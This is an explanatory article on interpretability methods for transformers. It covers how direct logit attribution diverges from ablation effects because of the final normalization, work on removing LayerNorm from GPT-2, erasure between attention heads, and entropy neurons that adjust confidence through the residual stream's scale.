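# Nonlinear readout from component activations to output probabilities in transformers

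## How a transformer turns component outputs into probabilities

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It takes in text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. It usually has a dozen or more layers between input and output. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information from earlier token positions to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons that works on one position at a time. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain a model's predictions by what these components do.

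Much of the research in that field measures how much a given head or neuron contributed to a given prediction. Each part of the model adds its result to a running total, and the model computes its prediction from that total. Researchers can treat the prediction as a sum too and credit each part with a fixed amount. These amounts do add up, but that doesn't show that they predict what happens when a researcher removes a part, or that they predict changes in the probabilities as well as in the scores behind them.

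### The residual stream

At every token position a transformer carries along one long vector, which in the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 has 1,600 entries. It begins as the embedding of the token at that position, a vector that the model learned in training. Every head and every MLP layer then adds a vector of its own, and no step overwrites what is already there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. A component is any part that adds a vector to it: an attention head, an MLP layer, or a single neuron inside an MLP layer. It is convenient to count the embedding as a component as well. After the last layer the residual stream r at a position is then simply

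r = c(1) + c(2) + … + c(n)

with one term for each component.

An attention layer's output is a sum of one vector per head, although the usual code does not look like a sum. It concatenates the results of all heads in the layer and multiplies them by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues split that matrix into one block per head and got the same output by adding the heads' separate vectors, so each head contributes independently of the others in its layer.

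What a head adds has an inner structure of its own. For each position j up to the present one, the head multiplies the residual stream there by a learned matrix and gets a value vector v(j). It also computes an attention pattern, a set of weights A(j) that are never negative and sum to one. The weights come from comparing a query vector at the present position with a key vector at each of the others. The head then averages the value vectors with these weights and multiplies the average by an output matrix W:

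head output = W · [A(1)v(1) + A(2)v(2) + …]

The attention pattern settles where the head gets its information from, and the value vectors settle what it copies.

Indirect object identification (IOI), a common test task in this literature, shows what such heads do. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The correct completion is "Mary", the name that appears only once. They traced the behavior to 26 heads, including a few they call name movers. At the last position, a name mover puts on average 0.59 of its attention on the correct name, and what it copies from there raises that name's score.

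### Normalization, logits and probabilities

The model normalizes the final residual stream before turning it into scores. The older method, layer normalization, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. Many newer models use RMSNorm, which skips the centering and the bias and divides by the root mean square of the entries, a quantity proportional to the vector's length. Elhage and colleagues point out that everything except the division is a fixed linear map plus a constant, which one can fold into the next matrix. The remaining step divides every entry by the same number, σ(r), which changes from prompt to prompt.

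The next matrix is the unembedding. It has one row u(t) for each token t in the vocabulary, some 50,000 rows in GPT-2. The product of that row with the normalized residual stream is the token's logit, its score:

logit(t) = u(t) · r / σ(r) + b(t)

where b(t) collects the constants from the biases. Finally the softmax raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total over the vocabulary, which gives numbers between zero and one that sum to one. These are the model's probabilities.

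Adding the same constant to every logit in the vocabulary leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so a single logit means little on its own. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) reports that GPT-2's raw logit for the target token tends to be around −100, so a method that splits this number among the components mostly explains an arbitrary offset. Researchers therefore subtract the average logit over the vocabulary, or they take a logit difference, the logit of one token minus that of another. The logit difference equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities.

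Wang and colleagues used the logit difference to study indirect object identification (IOI). Over 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a logit 3.56 higher on average than the wrong one, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable. The model preferred the right name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time, but the average probability of the right name was only 49%. The wrong name cannot account for much of the remaining probability, so most of it must go to other tokens, which the logit difference doesn't measure. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports a score of 79.7% for GPT-2 small on the same task, presumably because it requires the right name to beat every other token.

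### Direct logit attribution

Put the sum for r into the formula for the logit, and the logit becomes a sum as well. Each component c receives the term

contribution of c to token t = u(t) · c / σ(r)

and the terms of all components, together with the constant b(t), add up to the token's logit. This is direct logit attribution. The σ(r) in the formula is the value from the actual run of the model, on the whole residual stream. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) spells out this convention: with the scale fixed at its observed value, the last normalization becomes linear and the contributions become additive. For a logit difference one replaces u(t) by the difference of two rows, and the arithmetic stays the same.

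In the 2020 blog post *interpreting GPT*, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist applied GPT-2's unembedding to the residual stream at the middle layers, as if the model had already finished. This often produced a sensible early guess at the next token. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the middle layers favored "oreceptor", and only later layers favored "oregressive". The technique, which nostalgebraist named the logit lens, shows the prediction at a given depth, after all the components up to that point have added their outputs to the residual stream.

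A year later, Elhage and colleagues multiplied each component's output by the unembedding, instead of the accumulated state. They argued that this was possible because the residual stream is a sum of those outputs, and they showed the result for single heads as a "logit effect". Their models had at most two layers and no MLPs, and their main argument left out normalization. In an appendix, they treat σ(r) as a variable reweighting of all the terms that pass through it. Later researchers applied the method to full-size models, where this reweighting is harder to ignore.

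The method is appealing partly because a single run of the model gives the contribution of every head and neuron, in the same unit as the model's output logits. A head's output is a weighted sum over positions, so its contribution can also be split by the token it copied from. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) used this split in *Summing Up The Facts* on prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", mainly in Pythia-2.8b. They found subject heads, which attend to the subject and raise things associated with it (Italy, Rome), relation heads, which attend to the relation and raise many countries at once, and mixed heads, which do both. Italy gets the highest logit because all three kinds of head raise it. Over their data set, subject heads supplied 18% of the final logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLP layers 30%, excluding several components that lowered it.

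In practice, the contributions of a model's components add up to nearly its actual logit difference. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied how models with three to four billion parameters learn invented sentence labels from a dozen examples in the prompt. They computed the contribution of every head and MLP to the logit difference between the right and wrong labels, then compared the total with the model's actual logit difference. The average mismatch was 0.045 nats in Qwen3-4B and 0.048 in SmolLM3-3B. (A nat is one unit on the natural logarithmic scale, so an extra nat of logit difference multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by about 2.7.) They ran the models in a low-precision number format, which may well explain the mismatch. In an example in *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026), the contributions add up to 0.04 more than the logit difference of 4.31.

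Some researchers omit the divisor σ(r). Wang and colleagues multiplied head outputs by the unembedding without it, noting in a footnote that the products lack the proper scale, and *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) also omits normalization from its formulas. This causes limited error within one prompt, since every component at the final position shares the same divisor, but more error in comparisons between prompts, where the divisor changes.

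A matching total of component contributions is weak evidence for an explanation of the model, because the match follows from algebra and would hold even in a model that nobody understands or one that computes nonsense. Gao and Gao call their decomposition an accounting identity and test their explanation by other means. The decomposition also attributes each nat to the last component that wrote it. In Qwen3-4B, the average logit difference was 0.68, of which attention heads in the last six layers supplied 0.66, but those heads mostly pass on what earlier heads collected from the labels in the prompt.

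### Removing and replacing components

One way to learn how a component affects the model's output is to ablate it, which means removing what the component outputs and running the model again. The simplest version sets the component's output to zero. Wang and colleagues found this noisy, perhaps because later parts of the model rely on the component's typical output as a constant. They instead replaced the output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. If a head's output indicates on every prompt that a name comes next, averaging keeps that information and removes only the information about which name.

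Ablating a component can measure either its total effect or its direct effect on the output. The total effect is the change in the output when everything downstream recomputes, so it includes the component's influence on later heads and MLPs. The direct effect is the change when all other components keep their outputs from the original run and only the component's own output vector is removed from the final residual stream.

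Papers define "direct effect" differently. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, hold σ(r) at its original value, so the direct effect of setting a component to zero is, by construction, the negative of its direct logit attribution. Wang and colleagues let the change pass through later MLPs but not through other heads. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) treats direct logit attribution as an approximation to the direct effect that linearizes the final normalization. Here, as in that last paper, a component's direct effect is the change in the output when we remove its vector from the final residual stream, rerun the normalization on what is left, and change no other component. Direct logit attribution estimates this change, and one can check the estimate.

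A component's total effect can be much smaller or much larger than its direct effect. McGrath and colleagues ablated the layers of a 7-billion-parameter model one at a time on 1,209 factual prompts. They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct one, since an ablation should also disrupt later computation, but for most prompts and layers it was smaller. Later layers compensated for the loss, by about 70% in the middle of the network. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give the example of a head that contributes 0.5 to the logit but whose ablation lowers the logit by only 0.2, which means that later changes have restored 0.3. Gao and Gao found the opposite pattern in Qwen3-4B. The heads in layers 21 to 29, which read the labels, directly contributed only about a quarter of the change in logit difference when the query switched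 class. Transplanting the outputs of twenty such heads from a prompt of the other class, on a somewhat different set of prompts, was enough to produce 60% of the full change. Most of the heads' influence ran through later layers, and direct logit attribution credits that influence to those layers.

That transplant is an instance of activation patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". One runs the model on the second prompt and saves its activations. Then one runs it on the first, replaces a single activation (such as the output of one head) with the saved value, lets the rest of the model compute as usual, and observes how far the answer moves from Rome toward Paris. Because the prompts differ only in the landmark, the result excludes components that deal with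 grammar or the English language, which ablation does not control for.

Patching results depend on which prompt the activation is copied from. If the answer needs two heads to work together, copying one of them from a prompt that elicits the right answer into one that does not will restore nothing, because the other head is still wrong. Copying one head in the reverse direction breaks the answer. If either head is enough alone, copying one restores the answer in the first direction and does not break it in the second. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore warn against treating the two directions as symmetric. Patching also requires a new run of the model for each component, which attribution patching avoids by estimating all the results from a gradient.

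### Where the linear account can break

Direct logit attribution holds fixed some quantities that an intervention may change. The divisor σ(r) depends on every component, so removing one rescales the contributions of all the others. Some neurons, known as entropy neurons, change a model's confidence mainly by changing this divisor. The output softmax is also nonlinear, so equal changes in a logit do not produce equal changes in probability. *IG-Lens* (2026) notes that direct logit attribution splits the logit additively but not the probability. A token's log-probability is its logit minus the logarithm of the softmax denominator (*Surrogate Fidelity*, 2026), so a component that raises the correct token's logit can still lower its probability if it raises competing logits more. Attention weights also depend on the input. Elhage and colleagues proposed freezing them by recording the attention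 patterns in one run and forcing the same patterns in a second, which makes the logits a linear function of the tokens in their attention-only models. If the input changes, however, the real patterns may change too.

### A toy model

A small example helps to distinguish these quantities. Suppose a model's residual stream has two coordinates, and three components write to it: A adds (2, 0), B adds (1, 0) and N adds (0, 4), for a total of (3, 4). Normalization divides this vector by its length, 5, to give (0.6, 0.8). The unembedding multiplies the first coordinate by 10 to get a logit of 6 for token X, and doesn't use the second coordinate. The hundred other tokens in the vocabulary all have logit 0. Since e⁶ is about 403 and e⁰ is 1, the softmax gives X a probability of about 403/503, or 80%.

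Direct logit attribution divides each component's first coordinate by 5 and multiplies it by 10:

| Component | Vector it adds | Contribution to X's logit |
|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 4 |
| B | (1, 0) | 2 |
| N | (0, 4) | 0 |
| Sum | (3, 4) | 6 |

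## Attention head contributions in GPT-2 with and without layer normalization

Direct logit attribution holds the divisor σ(r) fixed, although removing a component changes it. We can calculate the size of the resulting error in the toy model.

### Removing A and B from the toy model

Attribution credits A with 4 of token X's logit of 6, and B with 2. Without A, the stream is (1, 4) instead of (3, 4), its length is about 4.12 instead of 5, and X's logit is 10 × 1 / 4.12, or 2.43. Removing A therefore lowers the logit by 3.57 rather than 4. B still adds the vector (1, 0), but the smaller divisor raises its contribution to the logit from 2 to 2.43, which offsets part of the loss. Without B, the stream is (2, 4), and its length and X's logit are both about 4.47. Removing B therefore lowers the logit by 1.53 rather than 2.

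These two losses sum to 5.10. Yet removing both components leaves (0, 4) and a logit of 0, so together they cost the full 6. What a component's removal costs depends on which other components are still there:

| Component | Contribution by attribution | Loss when removed from the full model | Loss when removed after the other one |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3.57 | 4.47 |
| B | 2 | 1.53 | 2.43 |
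| Sum | 6 | 5.10 | 6.90 |

The average over the two orders of removal is 4.02 for A and 1.98 for B, so in this example attribution comes close to the effect of a typical removal. It is less accurate for removing one component from an intact model, which is the experiment researchers usually run.

The same arithmetic works for any component c. Let g be the old divisor over the new one, σ(r) / σ(r − c). After the removal, every surviving contribution is g times as large as before, which gives

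direct effect of c = contribution of c − (g − 1) × (logit − contribution of c)

where the logit leaves out the constant b(t), which the removal doesn't touch. The correction on the right depends on the rest of the logit and on how much the divisor moves. Suppose a head contributes 0.20 to a logit of 15, and removing it shrinks the divisor by half a percent. The other contributions, worth 14.8, then grow by about 0.07, and the logit falls by only 0.13. So a small change of scale can matter a great deal for a head with a small contribution. If a component's vector points against the rest of the stream, removing it makes the stream longer, g is below 1 and the correction changes sign.

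Rescaling of this kind can look like compensation by other components. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) defines the same ratio g for this reason. If g grows as an ablation gets stronger, the measured effect of every surviving component grows too, although the model uses none of them differently. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measures this effect for the backup heads in indirect object identification, which contribute more once the name movers are removed. With the downstream divisors frozen at their values from the intact model, the backup heads kept 81% of that growth, so rescaling accounted for about a fifth of it. The other heads had shown no growth on average, but their contributions fell slightly with the divisors frozen, so rescaling had hidden a small decline.

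### Fine-tuning GPT-2 to work without normalization

If the divisor were the same constant on every prompt, g would always be 1 and attribution would equal the direct effect. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, tried to make the divisor constant in GPT-2 small. The divisor varies little between tokens, except at the start of a prompt and at the marker that separates documents, so its average seemed a reasonable substitute. Substituting the average everywhere at once broke the model beyond repair. Its cross-entropy loss (the average negative log-probability it assigns to the actual next token) stayed far above 20, compared with about 3 for the intact model. Freezing the divisors a few at a time, with some fine-tuning after each step, worked much better. The best version reached a loss of 3.000 on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, against 2.966 for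 a copy fine-tuned the same way with its normalization kept.

In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Luca Baroni and colleagues, including Heimersheim, extended this to all four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced each normalization with an operation that still subtracts the mean and applies the learned gain and bias, but divides by a fixed number. This number is the average standard deviation over the tokens in the training batch when they made the swap. For the two larger models, they used a moving average over batches because a single batch gave unreliable estimates.

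They also split the normalization in front of each attention layer in two, one for the queries and keys and one for the values, because this kept training more stable. This gives GPT-2 small 37 normalizations to remove, three in each of its 12 layers and the final one before the unembedding. The team started at step 20 of fine-tuning by removing the normalization in front of the lowest layer's MLP, then moved up one layer every two steps. They went through the layers again for the queries and keys, and a third time for the values, and removed the final normalization at step 104. Training continued until step 300, at roughly half a million tokens per step. The loss typically jumped after a removal and then settled, with the biggest jumps after the MLP removals.

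This recipe failed on the two larger models, where gradients exploded during training. One difficulty is that in an ordinary GPT-2 the residual stream at the first position is close to ten times as long as elsewhere. Normalization hides the difference from later layers, whereas a fixed divisor passes it on. Baroni and colleagues therefore added an auxiliary loss at the final normalization:

auxiliary loss = λ × average of (σ − σ̂)²

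Here σ is the standard deviation of the residual stream at one position, σ̂ is its average over ordinary positions (all except the first and the document markers), and λ, between 0.01 and 0.1, sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty trains the model to keep the scale even across positions. In the medium-sized model without normalization, the residual vector at the first position ended up about as long as those at other positions, but this also happened without the penalty.

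To separate the cost of removing normalization from the effect of fine-tuning, they gave a control copy of each model the same number of fine-tuning steps with its normalization left in place. They computed the losses below on a filtered version of The Pile, a broad text collection, without the sequences that contain tokens absent from OpenWebText:

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned control | Without normalization | Cost relative to control |
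|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 | 0.065 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 | 0.063 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 | 0.009 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 | 0.017 |

Removing layer normalization raised the loss by a small amount, and by a very small amount in the two larger models. Fine-tuning alone also raised the loss on this data, and in GPT-2 Large it explains most of the gap between the normalization-free model and the original. But longer fine-tuning didn't close the gap between the normalization-free models and the controls, so normalization seems to give a small, lasting benefit.

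Heimersheim took his result as evidence that freezing the scale, as interpretability researchers commonly do, probably hides little of importance. That is a fair guess, but a model that learns to work without normalization may now do the same computation in other components. He notes that the original GPT-2 does not work at all with scales frozen at their averages until it is fine-tuned. Direct logit attribution instead freezes each divisor at its observed value, which is milder because it reproduces the original run exactly. It is an approximation only when used to predict the effect of an intervention.

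### Attribution against direct effect

With a normalization-free GPT-2 small in hand, Baroni and colleagues compared direct logit attribution with the direct effect for every attention head. They ran 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens from the filtered Pile and took the logit of the correct next token. They measured the gap between the two by the normalized mean absolute error:

error = average of |attribution − direct effect| / average of |direct effect| × 100%

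In the toy model, the direct effects of components A and B are 3.57 and 1.53, and the attributions are off by 0.43 and 0.47. These errors sum to 0.90, which is about 18% of the summed direct effects of 5.10.

| Version of GPT-2 Small | Error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.07% | 29.92% to 66.10% |
| Fine-tuned control | 57.85% | 38.52% to 74.52% |
| Without normalization | 0.00% | 0.00% to 0.00% |

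In the original model, attribution's estimate of the effect of removing a head is off by about half the size of a typical effect. The control's error looks higher, but the two intervals overlap so much that fine-tuning may have made no difference. Fine-tuning did not reduce the error, so the zero error in the last row comes from removing normalization.

That zero is a matter of algebra. If the divisor is a constant s, the direct effect is

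u(t) · r / s − u(t) · (r − c) / s = u(t) · c / s

which is the attribution. The experiment confirms that the code does what it should. What one could not have known in advance is that a GPT-2 without normalization would still be a good language model, and that the error in the ordinary one would be as large as 49%.

The 49% is an average over all heads and tokens, not the share of heads that attribution gets wrong, and the discrepancy for particular heads, such as the name movers, might be much larger or smaller. It also doesn't imply that the ranking of the heads is wrong. A constant factor can't correct for it, since Baroni and colleagues found no consistent proportion between the size of the discrepancy and the size of the effect. This fits the formula above, in which the correction depends mostly on the rest of the logit.

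The 49% error is for the logit of one token, and the published formulas neither subtract the average over the vocabulary nor take a logit difference. Raw logits in GPT-2 are typically around −100, so a 0.5% change in the divisor shifts a token's logit by about 0.5. Most other tokens' logits would shift by a similar amount, so the probabilities would barely change. If the 49% was calculated from raw logits, part of it comes from this shared shift, and the error for a logit difference could be quite different.

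Attribution divides the logit that the model actually produced exactly among its components. The direct effect is what the output would lose if one component were missing, and these losses need not sum to the logit. A researcher can correctly write that a head "contributes 4", but the 49% becomes a problem if they then claim that the logit would drop by 4 without the head. That claim is about an intervention, so in models with ordinary normalization, supporting it requires running the intervention or at least recomputing the final normalization. Recomputing the normalization takes little compute because the model's layers don't have to be run again.

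### Limits of the normalization-free models

Baroni and colleagues suggest that researchers can study a normalization-free GPT-2 in place of the original, with caution, because the two models' internals are similar but not the same. Exact attribution in the normalization-free model does not reduce the 49% error in the original. Removing normalization also did not make attribution patching more accurate.

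The new models are also overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, the average entropy of the predictions (how widely the model spreads its probability over tokens) fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and the calibration error (the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy) rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. One reason is that entropy neurons, which act through the final normalization, no longer have any effect. GPT-2 XL changes much less on ordinary text, where its entropy fell from 2.396 to 2.381. But on the unfiltered Pile, removing normalization raises the XL model's average loss from 2.4 to 130, and three sequences out of 10,000 cause nearly all of the increase. These sequences contain tabs, form feeds and similar tokens that were absent from the fine-tuning data, and after such a token the loss on a single prediction can reach millions.

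Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026) offer a possible explanation for this behavior in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*. With a final normalization, lengthening the residual stream doesn't change the logits. In the toy model, (6, 8) gives X the same logit as (3, 4), but with the divisor fixed at 5, the logit would rise from 6 to 12. Kanavalau and colleagues prove that, without the final normalization, cross-entropy training pushes toward a longer stream whenever the correct token already has the largest logit, because larger logits then lower the loss. In small models trained from scratch on simple stories, they found that the logits grew rapidly after the final normalization was removed. They prevented most of this growth by penalizing deviations of the scale from a fixed target. Baroni and colleagues instead compare each position's scale with the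 current average, which evens out the scale across positions but does less to stop it from growing at all positions together. This may partly explain why their models are overconfident.

Only the final normalization matters for direct logit attribution, because the direct effect does not pass through any other. It also seems to be the hardest to remove. Kanavalau and colleagues remove the internal normalizations by default but keep the final one, because this version was the most stable across their runs. Attribution would still differ from the direct effect in such a model.

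It is also unclear whether the result extends to models much larger or newer than GPT-2. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) reports removing all 25 normalizations from a model of GPT-2's scale with a different architecture. The model uses sparsemax, a relative of softmax that can output exact zeros, and the removal raised its loss by only 0.0087. Baroni and colleagues started work on Pythia, another family of open models, but ran out of time. The abstract of their 2025 paper said that layer normalization "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". The version for the 2026 ICLR conference, *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, claims only that it is not essential for comparable performance "in these models". Their conference slides still list as open questions whether removal works beyond GPT-2 XL and why the resulting models are overconfident.

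### Erasure in a four-layer model

Attribution can mislead even where the divisor never changes. Suppose an early component E in the toy model adds (5, 0) to the stream, and a later component F reads this and adds (−5, 0). The total is still (3, 4) and X's logit is still 6, but attribution assigns 10 to E and −10 to F. If we remove E and recompute F, F has nothing to cancel, so the logit stays at 6 and E's total effect is zero. E's direct effect is also misleading. It is a large loss, because it is computed with F's (−5, 0) left in place. A model without normalization would have the same problem, since no nonlinearity is involved.

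Elhage and colleagues suspected that some transformer components might clear out what earlier ones wrote to the residual stream once it is no longer needed. A model has far more neurons and head outputs than its residual stream has entries, so space in the stream is scarce. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in GELU-4L, a model with four layers, eight heads per layer and a residual stream of 512 entries. In this behavior, which they call erasure, a head writes a vector, later components use it, and another component reads it and writes its negative.

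To detect erasure, they measured how much of a head's output b is present in some other vector a, such as the residual stream at a later point:

projection ratio = (a · b) / (b · b)

A ratio of 1 means that all of b is present, and 0 means that none of it is. This ratio was tracked for every component on 300 random samples from the training data. The output of head 2 in the first layer stood out because its ratio stayed at about 1 through the second layer, then fell to 0.12 after the attention heads of the third layer. Six of the eight heads in that layer partly cancelled it. Their combined output had a median ratio of −0.907, which means they removed about 90% of the vector.

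This could have been a coincidence if those six heads always write in that direction, regardless of the early head's output. Janiak and colleagues therefore subtracted the early head's output from the value input of the third-layer heads, the part of the input that determines what a head copies, and left everything else unchanged. This raised the ratio after the third layer from 0.12 to 0.91. They estimate that about 85% of the erasure depends on the later heads reading the early head's output.

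They then examined how this affects direct logit attribution. At every position in 30 training samples, they computed the early head's contribution to the logit difference between the model's two top predictions. They compared this with the contribution of the erasing heads, counting only the part of those heads' output that came from reading the early head. The two were strongly anticorrelated (r = −0.702), and the fitted line had a slope of −0.613, so on average the later heads cancelled about 61% of the contribution attributed to the early head. The correlation was much weaker for the erasing heads' whole output. In an earlier version of the paper, Dao, Lau and colleagues (2023) reported it as only −0.159, against −0.716 for the part that came from the early head. They say this is because these heads do much else besides erasing. The pattern would therefore be hard to notice by comparing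 the heads' ordinary attributions.

For a more vivid demonstration, the team picked four tokens whose unembedding rows line up with the early head's output and wrote prompts that make the model predict them. For the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model gives "bottom" a logit 1.07 higher than "top". The early head's attribution also favors "bottom", but it hardly changed when the team replaced the head's input with 300 unrelated texts of the same length. This indicates that the head favors "bottom" regardless of the text, rather than inferring it from the prompt. The same replacement strongly changed the attributions of the four other heads that ranked highest on these prompts.

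These prompts are slightly weaker evidence than the rest of the paper. Their tokens were chosen to suit the head, and a contribution that is the same on every prompt could still be real, as a constant preference for certain words. The test alone shows that the head isn't using the prompt, while the projection ratios show that later heads remove most of its output. The paper recommends averaging attributions over many prompts with different correct answers, so that a constant preference cancels out, and checking them with activation patching.

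Janiak and colleagues studied one head in one small model and say it is unclear how far the result generalizes. A related mismatch occurs in larger models. *Shared relations, specific choices* (2026) compares a layer's contribution at a fixed final divisor with a derivative-based measure of its net downstream effect. The two have opposite signs for MLP layer 28 of Qwen2.5 and attention layer 13 of Llama 3.2, but the comparison does not establish whether erasure is the cause.

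## Neurons that change confidence through the final normalization

In the toy model, attribution gives component N a contribution of 0, because N writes only to the second coordinate, which the unembedding doesn't use. But N accounts for most of the residual stream's length. Removing N leaves the stream at (3, 0), which reduces its length from 5 to 3 and raises X's logit from 6 to 10, so N lowers the logit by 4. The correction formula gives the same result. With g = 5/3, N's direct effect is 0 − (5/3 − 1) × 6 = −4.

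The hundred other tokens keep their logit of 0, so X's probability rises from 80% to 99.5%. The entropy of the distribution, minus the sum of p × ln p over all tokens, falls from 1.41 nats to 0.05. X is the most likely token with or without N, but N changes the model's confidence by multiplying every logit by 3/5. Dividing all logits by a temperature of 5/3 before the softmax, a common way to make a model's output more random, has the same effect.

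### Entropy neurons in GPT-2

Real models contain neurons that work much like N. A neuron adds a fixed output vector w to the residual stream, multiplied by an activation n that depends on the text. Some neurons in GPT-2's last layer have unusually long output vectors, yet multiplying these vectors by the unembedding shows that they barely change the logits. Katz and Belinkov noticed these neurons in 2023 and guessed that they add a constant bias to the stream. Gurnee and colleagues found them independently and called them entropy neurons, because raising their activations changed the entropy of the output more than raising other neurons' activations did. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) worked out how they change the entropy in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*.

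A long output vector that does nothing would be strange. Training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which should shrink any vector that doesn't help the model. To find such neurons, Stolfo and colleagues compared the length of w with this quantity:

LogitVar(w) = variance over all tokens t of u(t) · w / (|u(t)| |w|)

The variance is taken over the cosines between the neuron's output vector and each token's row of the unembedding. If it is very low, the neuron adds nearly the same amount to every logit, and adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax output. Six neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small had both a long output vector and a very low variance.

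A singular value decomposition of the unembedding matrix sorts the directions of the residual stream by how strongly the matrix amplifies them. GPT-2 Small has 768 such directions, and the amplification falls sharply to almost zero near the 755th. Stolfo and colleagues call the space spanned by the last dozen or so an effective null space, because a vector in it has almost no influence on any logit. The six entropy neurons write almost exclusively to this space.

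When an entropy neuron fires, u(t) · r hardly changes for any token, but the norm of the residual stream grows, and σ(r) grows with it. Every product u(t) · r / σ(r) therefore shrinks by nearly the same factor, and the softmax output becomes flatter. The order of the tokens stays nearly the same, since only the constants b(t) are not rescaled. GPT-2 has a dozen directions that barely affect the logits through its unembedding, and they let it adjust its confidence without changing its answer.

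### Effects with a frozen and a recomputed scale

If this explanation is right, an entropy neuron should matter much less when the divisor can't move. Stolfo and colleagues tested this by replacing a neuron's activation n with its average n̄, which turns the final residual stream r into

r′ = r + (n̄ − n) w

They then computed two effects on the loss, where loss(a, s) stands for the loss when the model divides a stream a by the scale s:

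total effect = average of |loss(r, σ(r)) − loss(r′, σ(r′))|

direct effect = average of |loss(r, σ(r)) − loss(r′, σ(r))|

Their terms differ from the ones used so far. Their direct effect keeps the old scale, so it corresponds to what direct logit attribution predicts. Their total effect recomputes the scale, so it corresponds to the direct effect defined earlier, except that it replaces the neuron's output with an average instead of zero. It involves no other layers because only the final normalization and the unembedding follow the last MLP layer. In the toy model, setting N's output to zero changes the loss on X by 0.22 if the scale is recomputed and by nothing if the scale is frozen.

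The test used 25,600 tokens of C4, a collection of web text, and compared the six entropy neurons with 100 random neurons. For the random neurons, the total and direct effects did not differ significantly. For the entropy neurons the difference was large, and in some cases the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total. Across the whole last layer, the neurons with the largest share of their output vector in the null space also depended most on the normalization.

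Stolfo and colleagues expressed that dependence as one number, 1 − direct effect / total effect. They did not measure the effect of the changed scale by itself, because a neuron with a long output vector that boosts one particular token would also score high on that measure. Their ratio is high for neurons whose effect nearly disappears when the scale stays fixed. However, it does not exactly divide the total effect between the two routes, because both effects are averages of absolute changes and the routes can partly cancel on a given token.

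Baroni and colleagues provide a separate test with GPT-2 models that they fine-tuned to work without normalization. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* they located the three strongest entropy neurons of GPT-2 Medium (numbers 1083, 1108 and 3144) and set each to its average activation on 1,000 sequences. In the original model the loss rose each time, most of all for neuron 3144. It rose less in the fine-tuned control and did not change in the normalization-free model. The neurons in the normalization-free model still have the same long output vectors and nearly the same null space to write into, but lengthening the residual stream no longer has any effect, so an attribution of almost zero is correct for them.

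Removing normalization lowered GPT-2 Medium's output entropy by 12%, from 2.86 to 2.53, and the loss of these neurons explains only part of that drop. Setting all three to their averages in the original model reduced entropy by a little over 3% and changed the cross-entropy loss by just 0.1%. In GPT-2 Small, Baroni and colleagues matched the entropy of the normalization-free model by ablating three such neurons in the control, but the losses still differed by about 0.06. They conclude that more complex mechanisms also contribute to the overconfidence. In GPT-2 XL, ablating the top three neurons moved confidence in the opposite direction from the smaller models.

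### Other models and the leak in the null space

Stolfo and colleagues also found entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium, Pythia 410M and 1B, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B, but the strength of the mechanism varied. The changing scale explained about 80% of these neurons' effect in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30% to 40% in Pythia and Gemma. One factor may be dropout, which randomly switches off entries during training. Of two versions of Pythia 160M that differ only in dropout, the one trained with it had lower singular values, particularly among the last ten or so. This makes its null space more pronounced, but the comparison doesn't show that it has more entropy neurons.

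Entropy neurons do not always have long output vectors. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, looked for entropy neurons in Phi-1.5, Pythia-1.4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. In Llama-3-8B, the neurons that write most into the null space have shorter output vectors than the others, so the researchers dropped length as a criterion. The original method filters by length first, so it could miss these neurons.

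*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) examined whether entropy neurons, which regulate confidence, explain why chat models differ in confidence from their base models. It selected ten entropy neurons in the last layer of each model and found that base and post-trained versions largely share the same ones, with similar weights. It concludes that these neurons cannot explain the difference, but that conclusion is too strong to draw from weights alone. The same neurons could fire more or less often after post-training, and in the normalization-free GPT-2 Medium, entropy neurons lost their function completely even though their weights were unchanged.

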